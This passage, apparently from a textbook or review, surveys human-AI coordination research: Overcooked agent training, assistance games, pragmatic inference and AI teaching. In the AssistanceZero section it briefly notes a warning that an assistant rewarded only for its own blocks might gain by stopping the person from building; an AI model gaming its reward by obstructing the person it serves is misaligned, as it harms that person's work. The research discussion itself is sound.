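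Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and split the games in half. They cloned a human model from each half, using one as the agent's training partner and the other as a proxy for a new person. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with the first clone as part of its environment. In four of the five kitchens, they had to start with self-play and introduce the clone gradually, because an agent that started with a competent clone tended to leave the cooking to it.

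They compared this agent with a self-play agent, an agent from a group of three that had trained together, a planner that computed the best joint plan, and the clone itself. When paired with the proxy, the self-play and group-trained agents struggled to match even the clone, while the agent trained with the clone did much better.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The type of agent significantly affected the score ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < 0.01$). The clone-trained agent beat both the self-play and the group-trained agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people worked out the agents' habits and got out of their way, which the proxy could not do. Carroll and colleagues also attribute the smaller advantage to the clones used for Forced Coordination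 and Counter Circuit, which modelled people poorly.

### A varied pool instead of recordings

A group of three offers little variety. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, asked whether a larger and more varied pool of artificial partners could replace the recordings. Their method, fictitious co-play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, with different random starting weights.
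2. Keep three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with a random one in each game.

The new agent learns a best response to the pool $P$ as a whole:

$$\pi_{\text{FCP}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{\mu \in P} V(\pi, \mu)$$

The different starting weights lead to different conventions, such as clockwise and anticlockwise, and the early versions stand in for unskilled people. Because the partners are frozen, only the new agent can adapt.

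Including early versions of the partners in training mattered most. With a cloned human proxy, the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game, while a variant trained only with finished partners delivered 4.7. With an untrained partner, the full method delivered 8.6 and the variant 1.0. Increasing the number of self-play agents from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it further to 128 added almost nothing.

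In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more than teams with a clone-trained agent ($t(1707) = 7.8$), a group-trained agent ($t = 8.2$) or a self-play agent ($t = 12.3$), all $p < 0.001$. People also preferred it to the clone-trained agent, but this result was barely significant ($p = 0.047$).

Compared with the 2019 experiment, Strouse and colleagues had fewer recordings per kitchen, trained one agent for all five, and gave it a view centred on itself instead of a map. Their clones scored higher than the earlier ones in three kitchens and lower in two, so a weak human model does not obviously explain the result.

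However, a pool trained on the game's reward lacks partners who act on other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes extra work, so every self-play partner makes onion soup. A person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, and the fictitious co-play agent ruins it. Training more partners from different random seeds would not help, because none of them would have a reason to cook tomatoes. Strouse and colleagues had themselves warned that fictitious co-play may produce poor partners when the reward doesn't match how people approach the task.

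### Generated partners

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, combined the two sources of partners. Their method, GAMMA, trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder $q$ reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarises the player's style as a list of 16 numbers, $z$. The decoder $p$ predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. Training minimises

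$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t}) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid \tau)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of behaviour cloning. The second keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, and $\beta$ here sets how strongly. In every game, the agent trains with a new partner, created by drawing a new $z$ from that distribution. The partner's style is often between those in the data.

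The data can come from an artificial pool, from people, or from both. In the combined version, Liang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on an artificial pool and fine-tuned it on at most a few dozen human games. They then encoded the human games and took the average style, $\bar z$. They drew training partners from a bell curve centred on $\bar z$, so the agent practised mainly with humanlike partners.

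The study tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where players choose between onion and tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can spoil the dish. Two of the partner pools come from methods that aim for more variety than fictitious co-play. Maximum entropy population training (MEP) rewards the pool for spreading out its actions, and CoMeDi looks for partners whose conventions clash. The table gives the average scores with people.

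| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play pool | 26 | 34 |
| The same, with GAMMA | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi pool | 57 | 27 |
| The same, with GAMMA | 72 | 35 |
| MEP pool | 76 | 64 |
| The same, with GAMMA | 81 | 88 |
| Clone of human players | 54 | 85 |
| Human games, with GAMMA | 60 | 78 |
| MEP pool and human games, with GAMMA | 91 | 93 |

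The combined version scored highest in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues claim leads of 60 and 43 per cent over the most competitive earlier methods, but by their own scores the leads are about 20 per cent over MEP in Counter Circuit and 9 per cent over the clone-trained agent in Multi-strategy Counter. The 9 per cent lead is not statistically significant ($p = 0.426$). A soup is worth 20 points, so the lead in Counter Circuit is less than one soup per one-minute game.

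The clone-trained agent also scored about twice as much as fictitious co-play in both kitchens, reversing the 2021 ranking of these older methods. Liang and colleagues used 8 self-play agents for the pool, while Strouse and colleagues used 32, but in the 2021 tests a reduction of that size lowered deliveries by only about 14 per cent. The original version may have benefited more from training one agent on five kitchens than from its larger pool.

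In the earlier user study of *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), CoMeDi was the only method to score higher with people than an expert human partner did ($p = 0.045$). But it failed in the new kitchen because its pool contained no tomato cooks. Mixing onion and tomato strategies can leave the game in a state that nobody can repair, and CoMeDi avoids such combinations, so it left tomato cooks out. GAMMA could not generate them from data that contained none.

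### Many kitchens

All these agents trained in the same kitchens where they later worked with people. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on arbitrary layouts might have to learn more general habits, which could make self-play viable. Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that a single self-play agent trained on many generated kitchens could also work with people. Adding a varied pool of partners did not give good results.

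Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, made the combination work. They first trained a small pool of self-play agents across generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions, as in fictitious co-play. They then trained a new agent on random pairs of a kitchen $m$ and a partner $\mu$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\,\mu}\bigl[V(\pi, \mu;\, m)\bigr] - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

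where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the agent's error in predicting the next state of the kitchen. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent can only predict it well if its memory of the game holds information about the partner. Without this term, performance with unfamiliar artificial partners dropped clearly.

In the human study, 73 people played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, once with each of six agents. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher than the other five. Four of those had trained in the kitchen where they were tested: fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, and a method that rewards the agent for identifying its partner. The fifth had trained by self-play on many kitchens. People also rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating.

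Zhang and colleagues found signs that the agent had learned a model of humans, although nobody had built one in. A simple classifier could use the agent's internal activity to identify, better than chance, whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. In games with people, the same classifier's output loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience the players reported.

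### Is human data necessary?

In the kitchens where Liang and colleagues tested both artificial partners and human recordings, the best agent used the two together. Compared with the same method on the MEP pool alone, the recordings added only 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in Multi-strategy Counter, and the 5 points are barely more than the standard error of the difference. In the harder kitchen, the recordings clearly improved on the simpler pools, which had too few partners with the right strategies.

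Zhang and colleagues have the strongest result without human data. But their participants met no agents trained on recordings, so we can't tell from the study whether wide variety now beats the combined method. The study does show that an agent can work well with people in a kitchen for which no recordings exist. For many real tasks that is the more useful property, since recordings exist only for situations that people have already been in.

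There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit. In *Multi-Agent Autonomous Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Bandyopadhyay (2025) proves that knowing the members of a population act rationally and coordinate reliably with one another is not enough to choose a strategy that works with all of them, and bounds how many observed interactions would be enough. A foreign driver can be certain that the locals are sensible and never collide without knowing which side of the road they use, but can learn this by watching a few cars. On this account, an artificial pool can prepare an agent for both conventions, but if one wrong move causes a crash, the agent needs some information about people before it starts.

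A person can also give that information in words, without a recording of the task. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* uses a language model to turn a person's description of the behaviour they want into rough action probabilities. Training then penalises the agent for departing from these probabilities, much as piKL penalises departures from an imitated policy.

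### Do the kitchens test adaptation?

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trace most failures in Overcooked to poor coverage of states in training. A self-play agent sees only the situations that its own convention leads to. If a person leaves an onion on a counter the agent never used, the input is unlike anything in training and the agent may act arbitrarily. Training on more situations fixes this, even if the agent learns nothing about how partners differ. They therefore conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. In their replacement benchmark, covering every state is not enough, and some tasks require the players to work out a shared protocol during play.

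Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely. Their planner recomputes its plan after every step, so it doesn't depend on having encountered a situation before, yet it too scored far worse with the human proxy than with itself. They could run it in only two kitchens. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* attributed its method's success both to several humanlike conventions and to a policy that copes better with deviations from them.

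Zhang and colleagues provide newer evidence from a simpler game, where two players must meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents trained on many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both were new, they earned about half as much as the agent trained with a varied pool of partners. Conventions therefore cause some failures by themselves, at least in that game. In the standard kitchens, the effects of conventions and unfamiliar situations are hard to separate, because training with more varied partners also exposes the agent to more situations. Gessler and colleagues are probably right that a high score in those kitchens is weak evidence of adaptation.

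Another weakness of the score is that a team can earn it without much cooperation. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) describes Counter Circuit as a kitchen where players can do independent tasks with little interference. The human studies by Liang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both used this kitchen, as did *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025). People can also make up for a bad partner by doing more of the work. Some researchers therefore measure coordination separately. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, reports collisions per delivery and how fluent the teamwork felt to 40 participants.

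A more direct test is to change the partner and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) switched partners during a game, and an agent that stuck to its initial estimate of the partner's strategy lost reward in the second half, after the switch. Flexibility was a disadvantage in Forced Coordination, where the roles are fixed and a plain best response to a pool of partners beat the agents designed to handle many kinds of partner.

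Human partners change as they play. About half of the participants in the study by Liang and colleagues described themselves as Overcooked novices, and scores rose as participants played more games. The artificial partners in the pools never improve, so the agent learns to work around a beginner's lack of skill. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Coordination Ring. With a skilled partner, their agent puts its onion in the nearer pot, which needs two, and leaves the partner to add the last one. With a weak partner, it walks to the other pot, which needs only one, and completes a soup itself. This works well in a one-minute game, but a driving instructor trained this way, or with any other fixed model of the pupil, would keep intervening.

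## When the person teaches the machine: assistance games

In the Overcooked studies, both players knew that the team scored by delivering soup. In many other tasks, only the person knows what they want, and the machine has to learn it by watching and working with them, which makes the person the teacher. An assistance game describes this situation, and its solutions show that someone who wants help should often act differently from someone who works alone.

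### One reward, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an assistance game as a Markov game between a person $H$ and a robot $R$:

$$\langle \mathcal{S},\ \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, r\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle$$

Here $\Theta$ is a set of possible goals. The game begins with a state and a goal $\theta$ drawn at random from the distribution $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the person sees $\theta$. At every step both players act, see each other's actions and earn the same reward $r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The robot doesn't see this reward, so it has to work out $\theta$ from what the person does. The goal stays fixed, so the game cannot represent a robot that changes what the person wants.

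An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward from recorded behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with building a helper this way. First, a robot that observes someone making coffee every morning could learn to get coffee for itself, when it should help the person get coffee. An assistance game avoids this because the robot's objective is always the person's reward. Second, making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the heat. Inverse reinforcement learning does not account for such teaching. In an assistance game, the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach, because they get more reward later if the robot has learned the goal.

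The game is a Dec-POMDP, but an easier one than most. Because the person's only private information is $\theta$, a solver can find the best pair of policies by solving a single-agent POMDP with $|\mathcal{S}| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states. The robot needs to remember only its belief about $\theta$. At each step, the solver still has to choose a rule for the person that gives an action for every possible goal. With four actions and four goals, there are $4^4 = 256$ such rules. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a doctoral thesis, shortens the search by computing the person's best action for each goal directly. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the solution time from over six minutes to about a tenth of a second. Like any Dec-POMDP solution, the result is a joint plan that the person may not follow.

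### Why the best worker is not the best teacher

A small example from the 2016 paper shows what the person gains by teaching. A person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot at first considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

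Someone who ignores the robot makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. Only a person who likes both equally would make one of each. A robot that expects this behaviour responds to two staples by making 90 staples, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

Suppose the person's $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth $2 \times 0.51 = 1.02$ and lead to 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. One of each is worth 1 and leads to 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 now and ends up 4.08 ahead. Making one of each is the better choice whenever

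$$92(1-\theta) < 51 \quad\text{and}\quad 92\,\theta < 51,$$

that is, for $\theta$ between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Even when a robot assumes that it is watching an expert at work, the person does better by not behaving like one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert demonstrations.

They also tested this in simulation, with no real people. A simulated person steered across a grid whose cells carried different rewards, and the robot then had to collect reward from a random starting point. An expert demonstration goes straight to the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. An instructive path visits the other high-reward areas too. The program chose such a path $\tau$ by maximising

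$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ sums up the features of the cells on the path, $\phi_\theta$ is the sum that the robot would expect from somebody with goal $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much communication counts. In tests on 500 random reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after instructive paths than after expert ones. It did best when its model of the person was roughly but not perfectly rational. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between goals that share a best path.

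A person can also inform the robot by doing nothing. In the cooking game from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a person and a robot prepare either a sandwich or a soup. Both dishes need meat and bread, but only the soup needs tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. In the best joint solution, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes and a person who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting makes no progress on the sandwich, but the robot can infer from it that the person wants one, because someone who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes. Pairs that followed the joint solution always made the right dish. When the person acted as if alone and the robot interpreted their actions on that assumption, the pair failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes.

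Researchers call the person's behaviour in such solutions pedagogic and the robot's interpretation of it pragmatic. A literal robot instead assumes that the person acts as if alone.

### A ceiling on what a literal robot can infer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game shows how much a literal robot can miss. The person adds one block to a stack of two, and then the robot adds another. To make a square, both blocks go at the side. To make an L, one goes at the side and the other on top.

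Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability that the person wants the square. A literal robot that assumes a perfectly rational person expects a block at the side with probability 1 if the goal is the square and $\tfrac12$ if it is the L. After seeing a block at the side, its belief in the square is

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.25$ this comes to $0.5/1.25 = 0.40$. The robot acts on the more likely goal, so it needs a belief above 0.5 to build the square. At 0.40 it puts its block on top and completes the L. If the person instead puts their own block on top, the square is no longer possible and the robot again completes the L. A person who wants the square therefore can't get it. The same happens for every prior below one third, and being more careful wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes the person is perfectly rational.

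The ceiling appears whenever every best action for the true goal is also a best action for some rival goal. If the true goal has $k$ best actions and its only rival has $m$, including all of those $k$, the literal robot's belief in the true goal cannot exceed $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$.

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person anticipates how a literal robot would respond. In the model, this imagined literal robot is Boltzmann-rational. Each correctly placed block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. With a prior of 0.25 and a rationality parameter of 1, the imagined robot answers a side block with another side block 40 per cent of the time, and a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time. The person can then expect these rewards:

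| The person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The square | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| The L | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the L therefore prefers to put the block on top, as in level-2 reasoning. The pragmatic robot takes this into account, so a side block becomes strong evidence for the square. The strength of this evidence depends on the person's own rationality parameter. By the same formulas, the robot's belief in the square after a side block is 0.40 if that parameter is 1, 0.55 if it is 2, 0.86 if it is 5 and 0.99 if it is 10.

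Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough to reach the best possible joint strategy under three conditions. First, each goal must have its own signals, meaning that no action is the best choice under two different goals. Second, the pair must be able to signal and still get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal all along. Third, both players must be perfectly rational, in the limit. The block game meets the first two conditions, but the paperclip game meets neither, because people with countless values of $\theta$ share three signals, and the person with $\theta = 0.49$ loses a little reward by signalling. An algorithm can check the first two conditions about as quickly as it could solve the task with a known goal.

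The result also depends on the rationality parameter that the designer picks for the imagined literal robot. If it is 10, that robot is much more consistent and almost always builds the L, so a person who wants the square gains almost nothing by choosing the side, and the two placements look nearly equal to everybody. A person with a rationality parameter of 10 then moves the pragmatic robot's belief only to 0.32, which is worse than the literal robot's 0.40. Nobody knows which number describes real users, because Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in calculations.

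### AssistanceZero and 10^400 houses

A designer can work out the beliefs by hand when there are only two goals. The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has over $10^{400}$ possible goals, because each location in the grid may hold any of ten block types. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. A change that brings the building closer to the blueprint adds 1 point, and a change in the wrong direction subtracts 1.

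Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with a fixed human model, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from its rewards. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on the human model's actions, so the clearest pattern in the data was that placing blocks lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from building.

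AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network reads the history of the game and makes four predictions: which block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, which of its own actions look promising, and how much reward will follow. A tree search then plans ahead, drawing the person's moves from the predictions and averaging the reward over the possible goals:

$$\hat r(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} \hat p(\theta \mid h')\; r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

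where $h'$ is the history $h$ with the new actions added. If the network gives a 70 per cent chance that stone belongs at some location, placing stone there is worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ immediately. At 40 per cent it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait for more evidence or work elsewhere. After each batch of games, the network learns from the actual blueprints, the human model's actual moves and the choices that the search made.

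The table shows the results in simulation, on houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Human model | Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Behaviour cloning | PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| Behaviour cloning | AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
| piKL | None | 90% | 245 | – |
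| piKL | Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

The trained network did just as well without the search, so the advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation during play.

To choose a human model, Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight candidates and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with piKL models generally did best. Those trained with the two models that pursue reward without any human data did worst, so Boltzmann-like models, which predict people poorly, also produce worse assistants. The test is somewhat uneven because six of the eight models come from the same recordings of five people, which gives an assistant trained with one of those six an advantage when it is tested with the others in that group.

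The study with real people is therefore more informative. Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. With AssistanceZero they needed significantly fewer actions than alone (one-sided test, $p < 0.05$). On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human player 4.0. Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built something wrong and the person broke one or two of the blocks, it removed the other wrong blocks itself.

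This response to corrections came from training the assistant to predict the blueprint from everything the person does, not from a programmed rule. However, AssistanceZero computes a best response to a fixed human model, which solves only the robot's half of the game. A person who was teaching would adapt their behaviour to what the assistant has yet to learn, but the human model doesn't. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to chatbots, with messages as actions and the user's task as the hidden goal, but leave this to future work.

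### How people teach learning machines

Pragmatic robots rely on people to choose informative actions. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, studied how well people do this when they can teach only through rewards and punishments. They recruited 791 people online to train a cartoon dog that learned by Q-learning. Participants had to teach the dog to head for the door of its home from each of four tiles. It started on the tile next to the door, so they first had to lure it away and then reverse that lesson. After each move they set a reward between −1 and 1. Each participant trained three dogs, with 40 steps per dog.

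A computed optimal teacher needs 11 steps on average, whichever Q-learner it teaches, but people did far better with some dogs than with others. The table gives the success rates with and without a live preview of how a reward would change the dog's values. The preview made no significant difference to success.

| Dog | Success with preview | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, $\gamma = 0$ | 51% | 47% |
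| Q-learner, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 47% | 47% |
| Q-learner, $\gamma = 0.45$ | 37% | 35% |
| Q-learner, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 22% | 25% |
| Adds up all past rewards, ignores the future | 30% | 33% |
| Averages all past rewards, ignores the future | 27% | 26% |

A dog that looks ahead is hard to train because the value it expects from the next tile can outweigh a punishment. All the Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.9. Suppose the dog steps onto a tile where its best action is worth 0.9, and the participant punishes the step with −0.5. With $\gamma = 0$, the value of the step falls from 0 to $0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.45$, as the participant intended. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it rises to $0.9 \times (-0.5 + 0.81) \approx 0.28$, and the dog becomes more likely to repeat the step it was punished for.

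Ignoring the future is not enough, though, as the last two rows of the table show. The dogs in those rows remember all their past rewards. If a participant has rewarded a step to the left three times with 1, a dog that adds up rewards needs more than three full punishments before the step's value turns negative. For the Q-learner with $\gamma = 0$, one punishment takes the value from about 1 to −0.8. People therefore taught best when the dog ignored the future and let the latest feedback override most of the earlier feedback. Chuang and colleagues suggest that people expect a student to be predictable and easy to steer from one moment to the next.

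Part of the difference between dogs may come from the slider's limited range rather than from what people expect. The proof that all Q-learners are equally easy to teach lets the teacher give rewards of any size, but the participants' slider only went from −1 to 1. With that limit, some of these dogs may be harder for any teacher to train. The participants did adapt their feedback as the dog learned. When Chuang and colleagues shuffled each person's feedback and gave it to simulated dogs, none learned the task.

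If people teach purposefully but imperfectly, a learner may still gain by expecting to be taught. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, built a learner that compares the example its teacher chose with the examples the teacher passed over. A naive learner with parameters $w$ and learning rate $\eta$ follows the error gradient $g(x)$ of the chosen example $x$. The teacher-aware learner adds a correction:

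$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g(x) - 2\beta\eta^2\,\bigl[\,g(x) - \bar g\,\bigr]$$

The average gradient $\bar g$ is taken over all the available examples, each weighted by how likely a helpful teacher would be to pick it. $\beta$ sets how deliberately the learner assumes the teacher chooses. If $\beta$ is 0, the correction disappears.

Twenty university students then taught both kinds of learner which tiles on a five-by-five map were good, bad or neutral. At each step the students could see the learner's current estimates and ten arrows, each pointing from one tile to a neighbouring one, and they picked the arrow that seemed most helpful. On all five maps the teacher-aware learner came closer to the true values and collected more reward ($p < 0.01$). It learned less from the students than from a machine teacher that chose exactly as the model assumed.

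When Yuan and colleagues replaced the students with a teacher that picked arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more, because it treated random choices as deliberate. It could learn even from a simulated teacher that always chose the least helpful example, provided that its model of the teacher reflected this by reversing the sign of $\beta$. The benefit therefore depends on an accurate model of the teacher. The study also made teaching unusually easy by giving teachers ten ready-made options and showing them the learner's beliefs. A person doing a task next to a robot has neither, and their choices may look more random.

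### When the model of the person is wrong

In every assistance game, the robot uses a model of the human to infer their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, question whether behaviour can reveal goals at all. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$, which many different pairs of $R$ and $p$ can produce. For example, a learner driver who never looks over their shoulder may want to drive safely but have a bad habit, or may be perfectly rational and prefer not to look. They may also want to look but always do the opposite of what they want. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further recordings of the pupil's driving can't distinguish between them.

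Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't work here. The second and third explanations consist of the policy plus one brief rule, so they are almost as short as any explanation of the behaviour can be. The realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify both what the pupil wants and how the pupil falls short of it. The observer therefore needs an assumption about rationality that doesn't come from the behaviour.

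Designers of assistance games accept this and supply the assumption through the human model, which they can base on data. In the Minecraft recordings, participants had the blueprint in front of them, so the experimenters knew the goal and could measure how people fell short of it. This only partly answers the objection, because Laidlaw and colleagues still had to assume that participants adopted the goal they were given. An assistant for everyday use would also depend on people making the same kinds of mistake when they pursue their own goals.

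In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error in the model of the human can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an observer models a pupil as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. If the pupil brakes with probability $p$, the observer infers that braking is worth $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$ more than rolling on. Now suppose that an occasional distraction, which the model omits, lowers the braking rate by half a percentage point. This has a larger effect the closer the pupil comes to always braking. If the rate falls from 50.5 to 50 per cent, the inferred difference changes by only 0.02, but if it falls from 99.9 to 99.4 per cent, the difference drops from 6.9 to 5.1.

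The large errors that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan construct come from biases designed to do damage, but the researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Roughly, these assumptions require the likelihood of the behaviour to have a single, well-defined peak as the reward varies. In the braking example, this holds when the person brakes around 50 per cent of the time and fails near 100 per cent, where the likelihood is almost flat. An assistant can therefore learn more from close decisions than from a person who always does the same thing, and better human models are worth the effort where people face such decisions.

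Pragmatic robots can also fail by being wrong about whether the person is teaching. How much this error matters depends on how closely the person's signals are tied to the task. Hadfield-Menell paired simulated cooks with robots whose models of the cook were sometimes wrong. When the cook taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time, even if the cook sometimes made mistakes. When the cook acted as if alone, the rate was about 70 per cent for a rational cook and 40 per cent for one who sometimes made mistakes. Even a cook who is teaching has to get the meal made, so most actions keep their ordinary meaning.

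This protection disappears when actions serve only as signals. In the assistive bandit, a person who follows win-stay-lose-shift repeats a request after a success. If the robot takes a repeated request to mean failure, it learns to avoid whatever works best. Hadfield-Menell shows that when the robot interprets requests differently from how the person intends them, the pair can perform arbitrarily badly, even though the requests contain all the information the robot needs.

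The block game falls between these cases. With a prior of 0.25 for the square, a literal robot always builds the L and is right 75 per cent of the time. If everyone teaches, an ideal pragmatic robot is always right. But if nobody does, half the people who want the L put their block at the side and get a square, so the pragmatic robot is right only 62.5 per cent of the time. The pragmatic robot is right more often than the literal one if more than a third of the people who want the L teach.

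Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to the charge of sensitivity by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, even if its model is inaccurate. This is true in the block game. A person who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can place the block differently next time, while a person who wants the square from the literal robot can't get it with any move. Their argument depends on people noticing the convention and adjusting to it. The dog trainers adjusted their feedback as they went, but they failed about half the time even with the easiest dog.

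## How an AI teacher chooses what to show or advise

In an assistance game, the person knows the goal and the machine has to infer it. An AI teacher knows how the task should go and has to choose actions that leave the person able to do it alone. This is a planning problem. The state $k$ is what the learner currently knows, and the teacher's action $u$ is an example, a piece of advice or an exercise. A learning model gives the probability of each new state of knowledge. With $n$ lessons left, the best result the teacher can expect is

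$$V_n(k) = \max_u \sum_{k'} P(k' \mid k, u)\, V_{n-1}(k')$$

where $V_0(k)$ is how well a learner with knowledge $k$ performs without help.

Suppose a driving test covers only hill starts, and a pupil who has learned neither clutch control nor hill starts has two lessons left. A clutch lesson succeeds with probability 0.5. A hill-start lesson succeeds with probability 0.8 if the pupil has clutch control and 0.1 otherwise. A teacher that looks one lesson ahead picks hill starts both times, because a clutch lesson would not immediately improve the test score. The pupil then passes with probability $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. A teacher that plans both lessons teaches the clutch first, which raises the probability of passing to $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$.

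With three lessons, the teacher also does better if it checks the pupil's progress. The best fixed order is two clutch lessons, then one on hill starts, which gives 0.63. The teacher reaches 0.71 if it moves on to hill starts as soon as the pupil has clutch control. If the teacher can't see whether the pupil has clutch control, the problem becomes a POMDP and the teacher plans from a belief, such as the one knowledge tracing provides.

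### Teaching from inside the game

*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) studies a teacher that can influence the student only through the moves it makes in a game they share. For example, a robot that knows a building can block another robot that is heading the wrong way.

In their basic setting, each player has two actions, and the teacher wants the student to prefer one of the student's two. If that action always pays the student more, the student will find it alone. If it pays more only when the teacher makes a certain move, the teacher can simply keep making that move. If even the best payoff from the desired action is below the worst payoff from the other, no teacher can succeed. The remaining case is the prisoner's dilemma. The student's payoffs in the experiments were:

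| | Teacher cooperates | Teacher defects |
|---|---|---|
| Student cooperates | 10 | −13 |
| Student defects | 13 | −6 |

Defecting pays the student more whatever the teacher does, so repeating one move cannot teach cooperation.

The simplest student in the study is a "blind" Q-learner, which sees its own payoffs but not the teacher's moves. It learns like the slot-machine player in the section on how people learn, keeping one value for cooperating and one for defecting. Its learning rate is 0.1, and its temperature in the Boltzmann formula is $T = 1/\beta$.

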